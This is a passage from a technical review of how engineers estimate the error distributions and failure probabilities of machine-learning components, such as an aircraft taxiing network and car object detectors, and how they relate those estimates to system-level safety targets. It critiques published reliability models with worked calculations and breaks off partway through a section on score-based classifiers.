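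The true position is often unavailable in operation, so engineers can see that the inputs have changed without knowing how the errors changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed change on older data with known answers and measure its effect there. This requires knowing whether the population changed or the data became faulty. Paler images at the airport, for instance, could come from fog or from a dirty lens, which would call for different test images and different repairs. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

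For untested conditions, we can only calculate a worst case. If they make up a proportion q of use, they can add at most q to the exceedance probability. A claim that dangerous errors occur on fewer than one image in 10,000 therefore needs evidence that untested conditions are rarer than that, or that the aircraft will recognise them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews ways to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A warning that an input is unfamiliar, like the one Asaadi and colleagues proposed, doesn't measure the network's errors in the new condition.

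### Importance weighting and its cost

To correct for a new mix, the tester multiplies the test result for each input x by a weight, the ratio of how common such inputs are in use to how common they were in the tests:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{use}}(|e|>L)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[|e_i|>L]$$

The weighting works because averaging over the test inputs multiplies each term by p_test, which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves p_use. For this, p_test must be above zero for every input that occurs in use. If 100 of 10,000 test images show fog and fog appears in 10 per cent of images in use, each foggy test image has a weight of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 and each clear one 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91.

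The estimate now depends heavily on a few images, so it is less precise. If every error has the same variance σ² and the errors are independent, their weighted average has a variance of σ²Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n_eff errors has a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

| Fog in use | Weight of a foggy image | Weight of a clear image | Effective sample size |
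|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 396 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The formula overstates the precision of the estimated exceedance probability, because the outcome varies far more in fog than in clear weather. When fog makes up 10 per cent of real use, the estimate is 5.1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. About 1,900 images drawn directly from real use would give the same standard error.

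*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when the effective sample is small, and links small effective samples to having many features describe each input. If ten independent features each shifted as much as fog does when it rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the effective sample would be 10,000 × 0.55¹⁰, or about 25 images. The study recommends selecting fewer features before weighting, but a tester who drops a feature that affects the error can no longer correct for a change in that feature.

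In *JAWS* (2022), the coverage of weighted prediction intervals varied more from trial to trial as the distribution shift grew. The spread in coverage almost exactly matched that of unweighted intervals built from a correspondingly smaller sample.

Raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1 flattens them, which reduces the variance. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) describes this method for training a network, where lower variance can justify some bias. In a safety estimate, that bias can be dangerous. With λ = 0.5 and the weights rescaled to average 1, fog would count as only 3.2 per cent of use, and the estimated exceedance probability would fall from 5.1 to 1.7 per cent.

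Testers usually have to estimate the weights too. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) found in simulations that estimating them need not make the result less precise. Estimating the test distribution from a separate sample increased the variance. Estimating it from the test inputs themselves did not increase the variance when the sample from real use was as large as the test set, and gave a lower variance than the true weights when that sample was four times as large. In the fog example, if 120 of the 10,000 images happened to show fog instead of the expected 100, weights based on the actual 120 would correct for the extra 20, but the true weights would not.

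### The 2022 reliability model

Dong and colleagues build the operational profile directly into their estimate of a classifier's failure probability. They divide the input space into small cells and write the probability λ of a wrong label on a random input as

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i and λᵢ is the probability of a wrong label within that cell. They estimate it in four steps.

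1. Choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. This relies on a finding that images with different labels are at least a minimum distance apart in common datasets.
2. Fit a kernel density estimate to operational data and multiply the density at each cell's centre by the cell's volume to get Opᵢ. The data for this step need no labels.
3. Run the classifier on random points in each cell and count the wrong labels to get λᵢ. If a cell contains labelled data, use that label as the true one. If it is empty, use the label that the classifier itself gives most often. If it contains data with different labels, set λᵢ to 1.
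4. Combine the cells. If all the estimates are independent, the mean and variance of λ are

$$E[\lambda]=\sum_i E[\lambda_i]\,E[Op_i]$$

$$V[\lambda]=\sum_i\Big(E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[Op_i]+E[Op_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i]+V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i]\Big)$$

The variance formula shows whether to run more tests or collect more usage data. If fog is a single cell with a 10 per cent share of use, give or take 3 points, and a 50 per cent failure probability, give or take 5 points, the uncertainty in its share contributes 0.5² × 0.03² = 0.000225 to the variance. That is nine times the contribution from the uncertainty in its failure probability, which is 0.1² × 0.05² = 0.000025.

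Dong and colleagues tried the model on three artificial datasets of points in a square, one of them from a Siemens Mobility challenge. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. Their formula for an upper bound at 97.5 per cent confidence adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean. The printed bounds appear to add 1.96 times the variance instead, which is much smaller, so the last column gives recalculated bounds.

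| Dataset | Test error | Plain average of the cells | Average weighted by the profile | Printed bound | Recalculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.490% | 0.88% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.832% | 1.6% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.525% | 0.80% |

On the Siemens data, the profile raises the estimate because inputs are most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

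It is harder to explain why the estimates are so far below the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to classifiers that are robust to small changes in their inputs. But they also assume that the data represent real use, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, which presented the first version of the model, notes that ordinary test accuracy estimates the same probability under that assumption. The two figures should then differ only by chance, yet on the sparse data they differ almost tenfold. One reason may be how the model treats empty cells. If a classifier gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the vote makes that label the "true" one and the cell is counted as error-free.

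### Scaling the model to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images have too many dimensions for anyone to test every cell. In the first version, the researchers tested only the most-used cells and suggested assigning the rest either an average failure probability or the worst case of 1. If the tested cells covered 99 per cent of use, assuming the worst case for the rest would make the overall estimate at least 1 per cent, which is too high for a strict safety target.

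In the 2022 version, Dong and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, to reduce each image to between 8 and 16 numbers. They estimate the profile in this compressed space, draw a random sample of the collected images, test the classifier on small variations of each, and average the results with weights proportional to the estimated density. This seems to count the profile twice. If the collected images represent real use, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and the weighting then increases their influence on the average again.

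For handwritten digits, the first version gave an estimated failure probability of 3.65 per cent, about 77 times the second version's 0.047 per cent, although the classifiers had the same test error of 2.35 per cent. For small colour photographs, the two versions gave 32 and 23 per cent, with a test error of about 8.5 per cent in both. Because the estimate depends this much on how the researchers construct the cells, it is weak support for a numerical claim.

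Agreement was better on a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs, where the model's estimate matched the result from 100,000 random samples. Dong and colleagues also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object and to a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability. It also lowered the robot's average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can make a system less reliable.

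They are open about the model's assumptions and doubt that any other model achieves the same rigour with weaker ones.

| Assumption | Their comment |
|---|---|
| The minimum distance between classes can be estimated from existing data | Hard to do; repeat the estimate as labelled data arrive |
| The data represent real use | Often false, because developers collect balanced training data; weights or synthetic data can help |
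| Each cell has one true label | Follows if the minimum distance is right |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | Strong, because it may do worse than that in some regions |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Plausible for small cells, but needs justification in a safety case |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | Hard to justify; made mainly to keep the mathematics manageable |
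| For images, sampling the cells is the main source of uncertainty | Arguable if the other estimates are fairly reliable |

Independence cannot hold exactly, because the cells' shares add up to 1. Neighbouring cells also get their shares from the same smooth density, so their errors tend to have the same sign, which the variance formula leaves out.

The taxiing network raises another difficulty because the true position varies continuously, so no cell has a single right answer. A tester could replace λᵢ with the probability that the network's error exceeds a limit in cell i, but would need a simulator to supply the true position for every new image.

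### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use far fewer and larger cells, which they call situations. A situation is a combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. For each one they keep a count of successes r and failures s, and calculate an expected success rate and an uncertainty u:

$$\text{expected success rate}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}\qquad\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

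The first is the mean of the beta distribution described earlier for pass-or-fail tests. The second falls from 1 towards 0 as evidence accumulates. They then combine the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials but stayed less certain for rare situations. The more realistic experiment used an object detector on 10,000 street photographs from the BDD100K collection, and counted each person as a success if the detector found them and a failure if it missed them.

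| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The global rate obscures the result for fog, although 22 people are too few to measure that result well. Several of them may also have appeared in the same photograph, so they may not be independent tests.

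When Herd and colleagues combined their estimates for the separate situations, they got the same 65 per cent success rate as for the pooled data, with about 21 times the uncertainty. The rates matched, as expected, because the researchers took each situation's share from the same photographs. They did not try a different mix of situations, for which separate estimates would be most useful. If fog at dawn or dusk rose from 0.09 to 10 per cent of cases and the other situations kept their relative proportions, the expected success rate would fall to about 61 per cent, but the pooled estimate would still be 65 per cent.

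### When the situation is uncertain

A car's situation may be uncertain, so Herd and colleagues divide each result among the possible situations. If the car has an 80 per cent chance of being in clear weather and a 20 per cent chance of being in fog, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to that for fog. They never tested this rule with uncertain situations, because their simulation always provided the true one.

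The rule has a flaw that more data cannot fix. Suppose a detector fails 1 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent of the time in fog. A weather sensor reports an 80 per cent chance of clear weather half of the time and an 80 per cent chance of fog the other half, and these probabilities are correct. The estimated failure rates would settle at about 10 per cent for clear weather and 21 per cent for fog, because the rule ignores that a failure makes fog more likely, raising a 20 per cent chance of fog to 88 per cent.

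Wrong labels do similar damage and, in rare situations, seem to create false confidence. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into other situations and concluded that this makes the situations look more alike without creating false confidence. But by their own formulas, if 1 per cent of the clear-day results (27 people found and 15 missed) were wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the expected success rate in that situation would double from 25 to 50 per cent and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

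The method records only whether the component passed or failed, and Herd and colleagues leave continuous errors to future work. Someone testing the taxiing network would need to count passes and failures separately for each error limit of interest.

### How finely to divide the conditions

If inputs come from two conditions and the mix changes, the overall exceedance probability changes by the change in one condition's share times the difference between the two conditions' exceedance probabilities. Dividing inputs by condition is therefore useful only if the errors differ between the conditions and the mix might change. *More Agents, More Reliable?* similarly recommends grouping inputs of about equal difficulty.

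Each division also leaves less data per condition. With no exceedances in 10,000 independent images, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 per cent, but only for the mix of conditions in the tests. If the tester divides the images equally among ten conditions and allows each limit a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the limit for each condition is 0.53 per cent. That is about 18 times as high, but it holds for any mix of the ten conditions.

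The number of combinations of conditions soon exceeds the size of any test set. Ten conditions with three values each, such as light, moderate and heavy rain, give 59,049 situations. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models to address this. In the simplest factored model, each condition shifts the failure rate by a fixed amount on a suitable scale, which requires only 21 parameters. This model would be wrong if, for example, rain and darkness together were much worse than their separate effects imply.

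Testers should also choose the divisions before they look at the errors. Suppose 5 per cent of errors exceed the limit in every condition and a tester examines 100 groups of 20 images. There is an 80 per cent chance that, by luck alone, 20 per cent or more of the errors in at least one group exceed the limit. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* reduces this risk by having an expert decide in advance the smallest group and the smallest change worth finding.

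Once the divisions are fixed, the test images don't have to follow the operational profile. If fog appeared in half of the 10,000 taxiing images instead of 1 per cent of them, the standard error of the exceedance probability when fog makes up 10 per cent of operation would fall from 0.5 to 0.08 percentage points.

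## How does a component's error distribution support a claim about the whole system?

Even an error distribution that matches real use describes only the component. The aircraft's position also depends on the controller that acts on the network's estimates. The aircraft can therefore break its 2-metre limit even when the network is accurate, and a controller can also hold it close to the line with rather poor estimates.

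A simplified model shows both cases. Let x be the aircraft's offset from the line and e the network's error. After each image, the controller moves the aircraft back by a fraction k of the estimated offset:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t+e_t)=(1-k)\,x_t-k\,e_t$$

If the network is perfect, e is zero and each step multiplies the offset by 1 − k. With k = 0.01, the offset shrinks steadily. With k = 2.5, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so the aircraft keeps crossing the line and ends up farther from it each time, even though every estimate is right. A controller can also break down. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, identify hazards of a similar taxiing system, including a malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line.

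For k between 0 and 1, substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives the offset after many images:

$$x_{t+1}=-k\left[e_t+(1-k)\,e_{t-1}+(1-k)^2e_{t-2}+\cdots\right]$$

The weights k, k(1 − k), k(1 − k)² and so on add up to 1, so the offset is a weighted average of past errors with the sign reversed. Averaging reduces errors that vary from image to image, but not a constant error. If the network's estimate is 1.3 metres too far right on every image, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft 1.3 metres left of the line.

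### Errors that persist

Suppose the network's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and k is 0.01. The table uses the earlier model of autocorrelation to show how the aircraft's position depends on the correlation between errors on neighbouring images. The error distribution is the same in every row.

| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Standard deviation of the aircraft's offset | Probability of being more than 2 m from the line at a given moment |
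|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 m | Practically zero |
| 0.95 | 0.40 m | About 1 in a million |
| 0.999 | 0.95 m | 3.6% |

Correlation also reduces a test's effective sample size, but that is a separate problem. Here, even a tester who knew the error distribution exactly could not tell which row applied.

Some hazards arise only after several bad frames in a row. Suppose an aircraft gets into danger only after five consecutive bad frames, and each frame is bad with probability 0.01. If the frames are independent, the probability that five given frames are all bad is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If errors persist completely, so that one bad frame means all five are bad, the probability is one in a hundred.

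Most real cases lie between these extremes. If a is the probability that a bad frame is followed by another, the probability that five given consecutive frames are all bad is 0.01 × a⁴. The last column below shows how often a new run of at least five bad frames begins, assuming 30 frames per second.

| Probability a that the next frame is also bad | Average length of a bad run | Five given frames all bad | New runs of five or more per hour |
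|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 frame | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.06% | 34 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.41% | 88 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 0.66% | 71 |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 0.96% | 10 |

The number of dangerous runs falls again at the bottom of the table because the same 1 per cent of bad frames is grouped into fewer, longer runs. These runs last more than three seconds on average, which gives the aircraft more time to drift. A tester therefore has to record how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

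Errors can also coincide with situations where they do more harm. Suppose the aircraft spends 1 per cent of its time more than 1.5 metres from the line, and the network makes a large error on 1 per cent of images. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on one image in 10,000. If the network makes its large errors only when the aircraft is that far out, perhaps because the line is then at the edge of the camera's view, they coincide on one image in 100. Feedback makes such overlap more likely, because one error can move the aircraft to a position where the next error is larger. Test images collected while a skilled pilot kept the aircraft on the line would include few from such positions.

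### The 2020 taxiing study

In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues tried to compute the system-level probability directly by modeling how the aircraft's position changes over time. Their model was a dynamic Bayesian network, which links variables so that the probabilities of some depend on the values of others, including values from a moment earlier.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| True cross-track error | Nine intervals across the runway, seven of them within 2 metres of the line |
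| Neural network's estimate of the cross-track error | Six intervals |
| Neural network's estimate of the heading error | Three intervals, with boundaries at −3 and +3 degrees |
| Outlier detector | Whether the image is unlike the training data |
| Image | Pixel values |

Only the true cross-track error is unknown in operation. In the model, it depends on its value a moment earlier, the two estimates from that moment (because the controller acted on them), the current image and the outlier detector's result.

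Asaadi and colleagues estimated these dependencies from about 37,000 images collected in a flight simulator at different times of day, in clear and overcast weather, with several controllers and several versions of the neural network. They trained 280 decision trees to assign probabilities to the nine intervals directly from the image. Their earlier error model could also give a distribution for the true position, by subtracting the predicted error from the network's estimate, but they found this too slow for images.

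The probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals. In the scenario Asaadi and colleagues illustrate, it was about 95 per cent. The model can also predict ahead without new images, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. They based the length of this forecast on the time an aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

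The system rejects the claim that the aircraft is within the limit when the probability of being outside reaches 30 per cent. The researchers and their industrial partners used engineering judgment to set this threshold, balancing the risk of running off the runway against that of stopping too often. They built the model to spread the probability evenly over the nine intervals when an observation is unfamiliar. Two of the nine are outside the limit, so an even spread puts only 22 per cent there. The system would therefore not reject the claim even when the model's output gave no information about the aircraft's position.

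Asaadi and colleagues checked the model by comparing it with the original system in conditions that were new to both. They counted an estimate of less than 2 metres from the original system as classifying the aircraft as within the limit. Sensitivity is the proportion of cases truly within the limit that each method classified as within it, and specificity is the proportion of true violations that each method classified as violations.

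| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Original system: sensitivity | Original system: specificity | Bayesian model: sensitivity | Bayesian model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
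| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

In overcast weather at 12:15 pm, the original system missed 99 per cent of the violations. Its perfect sensitivity to safe cases means little there, because it placed the aircraft within the limit almost every time. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the network's estimates are biased under those conditions. The Bayesian model caught 99 per cent of the violations but raised a false alarm in a fifth of the safe cases. If the aircraft were outside the limit 1 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of the model's alarms would be real.

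The study does not give the number of violations for each test, so a specificity of 1 could be based on thousands of cases or on a handful. The comparison also provides little evidence about error distributions, because the decision trees themselves estimate the aircraft's position from the image. The Bayesian model may do better simply because it contains a second, better estimator. Also, a 95 per cent probability at one moment is not enough to support a claim about a whole taxi run.

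### Replacing the component with its errors

Testers can also connect the two levels by simulating the whole system without the component. The simulator takes the true position, adds an error drawn from the component's error distribution and passes the result to the controller. Engineers call the part that supplies these errors a perception error model. This approach needs no realistic camera images and lets testers run far more trials, including many with rare errors.

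A simulation's result depends on what its error model includes. If a simulation of the earlier example drew each error independently when the true correlation was 0.999, the aircraft's offset would have a simulated standard deviation of 7 centimetres instead of 95.

Perception error models date back to at least 2018. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2025) presents a more detailed one for self-driving cars, where the component is a detector that locates other road users in camera images. The model takes the true positions of all objects and a map, and generates detections like those the real detector might produce. It can miss objects, report the same object twice or report one that isn't there, and the errors on neighbouring objects can be related.

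The EMPERROR paper measured how far each error model's accuracy differed from the real detector's across levels of detection confidence. For one detector's position errors, the difference was 0.479 for a single normal distribution that ignored the scene, 0.116 for the best model that treated each object separately, and 0.053 for EMPERROR. The single distribution was therefore by far the worst substitute for the detector on position errors. One of the simpler models matched EMPERROR on orientation errors.

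Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for plausible errors that would make a car's planning program choose a path that hits another object within three seconds. The planned path led to a collision in 3.36 per cent of scenes with EMPERROR's typical errors for one detector, and in 6.20 per cent with the worst errors the search found. The errors behind the collisions were no larger or more spread out than the real detector's. They were dangerous because of where they fell in the scene, which a distribution of error sizes does not show.

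The 6.20 per cent does not estimate how often a real car would crash. Although the search keeps errors within set limits and penalises those that are unlikely under the error model, it selects the most harmful errors it can find instead of drawing errors as often as they would occur. The planner was also a simple prototype, and other road users could not react to it.

### The same errors with different controllers

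Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, put an error model into the equations of the control loop so that they could prove properties of the system as well as simulate it. The model includes random noise, a bias of limited size, and missed detections that can persist. A Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, models how the detector switches between working and failed. In their example, a car follows another and updates its control every hundredth of a second. At each step, a working detector fails with probability 0.2 and a failed one recovers with probability 0.3. The detector therefore misses the car ahead 40 per cent of the time, in gaps averaging about 33 milliseconds.

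In a companion study, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three common types of controller under such errors, along with one they had designed with missed detections in mind. When the detector missed the car ahead about 11 per cent of the time and that car held a constant speed, all four controllers settled at a safe distance. When the misses rose to about 43 per cent and the car ahead kept changing speed, the three common controllers failed to hold a stable distance, and some runs ended in collisions, while the fourth controller still kept its distance. The error process was the same for all four, so the detector's error rates alone could not have shown whether the car was safe.

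The new controller relies on favourable assumptions. It uses different settings when the detector misses the car ahead, which requires misses to be identified as they occur, and it still receives an estimate of relative speed. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the rates of failure and recovery as known, although these could vary with weather, traffic and light.

Both studies prove mean-square stability, which means that the average squared deviation from the desired distance eventually stays below some bound. This can be a weak guarantee for safety. If the desired gap is 5 metres and the bound is 0.25 square metres, the probability of a deviation of 5 metres or more at any moment can be as high as 0.25 / 25 = 1 per cent.

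### Worst-case bounds

A limit that no error can exceed gives a much stronger result. In the taxiing model, suppose that k is between 0 and 1, every error is at most ε in size, and the aircraft starts within ε of the line. Then

$$|x_{t+1}|\le(1-k)\,|x_t|+k\,|e_t|\le(1-k)\,\varepsilon+k\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon$$

The aircraft stays within ε of the line no matter how long the errors last or what situations they occur in. The argument does not require probabilities.

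The bound is hard to justify. Component B's errors have no upper limit, and tests on a finite set of images cannot establish one. Limiting the network's estimates to the width of the runway, as suggested earlier, gives a bound far too wide to show that the aircraft will stay within 2 metres of the line.

A bound that holds for most runs is easier to support. As described earlier, 59 independent taxi runs let a tester claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of runs contain no error larger than the largest one observed. If that error was 1.2 metres and the aircraft starts each run within 1.2 metres of the line, it stays within 1.2 metres in at least 95 per cent of runs. The claim applies only to the controller used in the tests, because another controller would steer the aircraft to different positions, where the images would differ.

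For a stricter claim, the engineer can add up the probabilities of a large error on each image of a run. The sum is an upper limit on the probability of at least one large error during the run, even if the errors are related. A five-minute run at 30 images per second has 9,000 images, so to keep the limit below one in a million, the probability of a large error on each image would have to be below about one in nine billion.

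### Scoring errors by the response they demand

The earlier formula for expected harm gave each error a harm h(x) that depended only on its size. If harm also depends on the situation s, such as the aircraft's position and speed, the expected harm is

$$\iint h(x,s)\,p(x,s)\,dx\,ds$$

and the engineer needs the joint distribution of errors and situations. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, apply this idea to cars. They score each missed object by the hardest braking it would demand, and each phantom object, one that the detector reports but that does not exist, by the unnecessary braking it would cause over its lifetime. A third score gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

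Suppose a car approaches an object at a closing speed v, the distance is R and the car takes t seconds to react. If neither would otherwise change speed, the car must brake at

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2\,(R-v\,t)}$$

to avoid a collision. At 15 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object 50 metres ahead requires about 2.5 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. At 20 metres the figure is 7.3, an emergency stop. An ordinary count of missed objects treats the two cases alike.

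For phantoms, the score is the average braking multiplied by the duration. A 12-second phantom that required only 1.46 metres per second squared scored 17.5 metres per second, higher than the 9.5 for a 1.5-second phantom that required 6.4 metres per second squared. The score is not a literal loss of speed, since the largest in the study was 200 metres per second, or 720 kilometres per hour.

Kaul and colleagues scored the errors of three detection systems on two collections of driving data. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. Ranking systems by total error score could also reverse their ranking by number of errors. On one collection, CenterPoint detected 40,172 cars that weren't there and AB3DMOT detected 36,239, but AB3DMOT's false detections lasted longer and its total error score was about 50 per cent higher. On the other collection,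 CenterPoint had the higher total, so neither system was better on both.

Many of the errors above the thresholds were probably harmless too. The method ignores lanes and road boundaries when it checks whether a collision is possible. In one collection, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the car's path and were typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify that a car is safe.

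### From a system target to a component requirement

The calculation can also start from an acceptable accident rate and work back to the errors a component may make. Denney and Pai use an example target of one lateral runway excursion per million taxi operations. The system has barriers such as a monitor, backups for perception and control, and emergency braking, so the taxiing network does not have to meet this target alone. If the aircraft strays too far from the line in one operation in 1,000 and emergency braking then fails one time in 1,000, excursions occur in one operation in a million.

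That multiplication assumes the two failures are independent. Denney and Pai's example is a wet runway at dusk with low visibility, where the network may err more often and the brakes may work less well. Suppose 10 per cent of operations are in such conditions. If each failure has a probability of 0.91 per cent there and 0.01 per cent elsewhere, both still average 0.1 per cent, but excursions occur about 8 times per million operations.

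The target's allowance of one excursion per million operations also has to be shared between conditions. Denney and Pai give an example limit of one excursion per 100,000 operations for a scenario that accounts for 10 per cent of operations. A scenario at that limit would use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the other 90 per cent.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends the derivation to the level of single images. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

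1. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor consequences, such as a missing warning, up to once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree assigns part of this to missed signs, 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves it because a flight encounters two signs on average, which leaves 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
3. The system fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of failure is

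$$P(\text{not confirmed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

4. This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 in 100,000.

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus be good enough for a system that may fail only twice in 10,000 operations. The gain comes entirely from misses being independent between images. If glare hid one sign in 100 during the whole approach and the network missed the others in about 9 per cent of images, the overall miss rate per image would still be 10 per cent, but the system would miss at least 1 per cent of signs, 50 times the target. If every miss lasted the whole approach, the system would miss 10 per cent of signs, and the miss rate per image would have to be 2 in 10,000 to meet the target.

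Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but says the calculation only sets requirements, which a tester must verify on realistic image sequences. This is a fair defence if the tester checks all of Pai's requirements, because one of them repeats the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the complete sign-detection function. A tester who checked only the miss rate per image could approve a system that fails far too often.

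Pai calculates that estimating the miss rate per image to within 0.012 requires at least 26,393 independent images. Directly verifying the limit for the complete function takes much more data. By the rule of three, it requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a single failure, or 180,000 images. Pai also leaves out false alarms and notes that this makes the requirements too lenient.

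### Confidence in an argument and confidence in a system

Some methods compute one confidence figure for a whole assurance case. They assign a confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the figures according to the structure of the argument. The result can be implausibly low. If an argument needs 20 claims to be true and each has an independent confidence of 95 per cent, the total is 36 per cent. If the author merged the claims into ten broader ones and gave each of those 95 per cent, the total for the same system would be 60 per cent. The result can also be too high. Three pieces of evidence that each give 50 per cent confidence combine to 87.5 per cent if any one of them is sufficient and they are independent, but they may not be independent, since all three may come from the same test images.

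Denney and Pai proposed a method of this general kind in 2011. In the 2020 study, Asaadi and colleagues concede that such methods depend on subjective data and are hard to validate in a repeatable, objective way, but they say their own assurance measures concern the system, not the argument. A simulator records whether the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line, so a tester can take all the moments when the model gave this a 95 per cent probability and count how often it was true. Nobody can make a similar count for the probability that an argument is sound.

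The reply answers the objection for the quantity Asaadi and colleagues measure, although their sensitivity and specificity figures test only the decisions made with the 30 per cent rule, not whether events given a 95 per cent probability happen 95 per cent of the time. The calculation also leaves out whether the simulator resembles the airport and whether the model includes the right variables. Those judgments still have to be made in the written argument, and Asaadi and colleagues attach no probability to them.

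## What takes the place of an error distribution for classifiers and language models?

The taxiing network outputs a distance, so a tester can calculate its error by subtracting the true distance. Many learned components don't produce outputs that allow this. A classifier labels a tumour correctly or incorrectly, and a language model asked to cancel a flight booking either cancels the right one or does not. If a tester records only passes and failures, the error distribution reduces to a failure rate.

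Other quantities still vary for classifiers and language models. Most classifiers calculate a numerical score before choosing a label, and the score varies from input to input. A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own probability of failure. Failures also vary in how much harm they do.

### The distribution of a classifier's score

Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, estimate a failure probability from the scores. Their classifier puts an input in class 1 if its score s is zero or more, and in class 0 if the score is negative. If the scores of inputs that belong to class 1 are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong label for such an input is

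$$P(s<0)=\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The score is not an error, because there is no true score to compare it with. Its scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every score changes no labels. Only the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero matters.

A tester has to estimate μ and σ from a limited number of scores. The method therefore uses a lower confidence limit for the mean and an upper one for the standard deviation. If these limits have independent probabilities γ and η of being wrong, the bound on the failure probability is

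$$(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_{\text{low}}}{\sigma_{\text{high}}}\right)+\gamma+\eta-\gamma\eta$$

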